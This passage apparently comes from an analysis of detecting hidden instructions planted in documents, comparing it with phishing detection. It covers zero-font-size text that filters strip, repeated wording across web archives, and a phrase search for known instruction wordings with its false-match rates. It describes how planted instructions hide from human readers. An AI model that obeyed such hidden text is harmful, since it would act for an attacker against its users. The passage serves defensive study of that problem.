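The lack of user reports is harder to make up for. Reports gave the phishing detectors new training examples and a partly independent list of attacks for estimating recall. Planted instructions cannot reveal new types of attack.

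Barracuda's mail filter ignores text with a font size of zero, because attackers use it to confuse filters and the human recipient never sees it. Copying this would harm a scan for hidden instructions, because that text may be the attack. A company that scans the cleaned text from its phishing filter could therefore miss evidence that the filter has already removed.

A web archive has the advantage of giving a scan many documents to compare for repeated wording. Phishing pages also repeat, and about half of those in Google's data from April to July 2009 came from a single campaign against one bank's customers.

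The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues used no data on senders or clicks, yet it produced only about 9 false matches per million pages, not far above the 3.6 per million for hijacked accounts. It did so by looking only for known wordings, a narrow target like that of Barracuda's product. A company scanning its own mail could combine such a search with sender history and probably get fewer false alarms than with either alone. Nobody has published a test of that combination.
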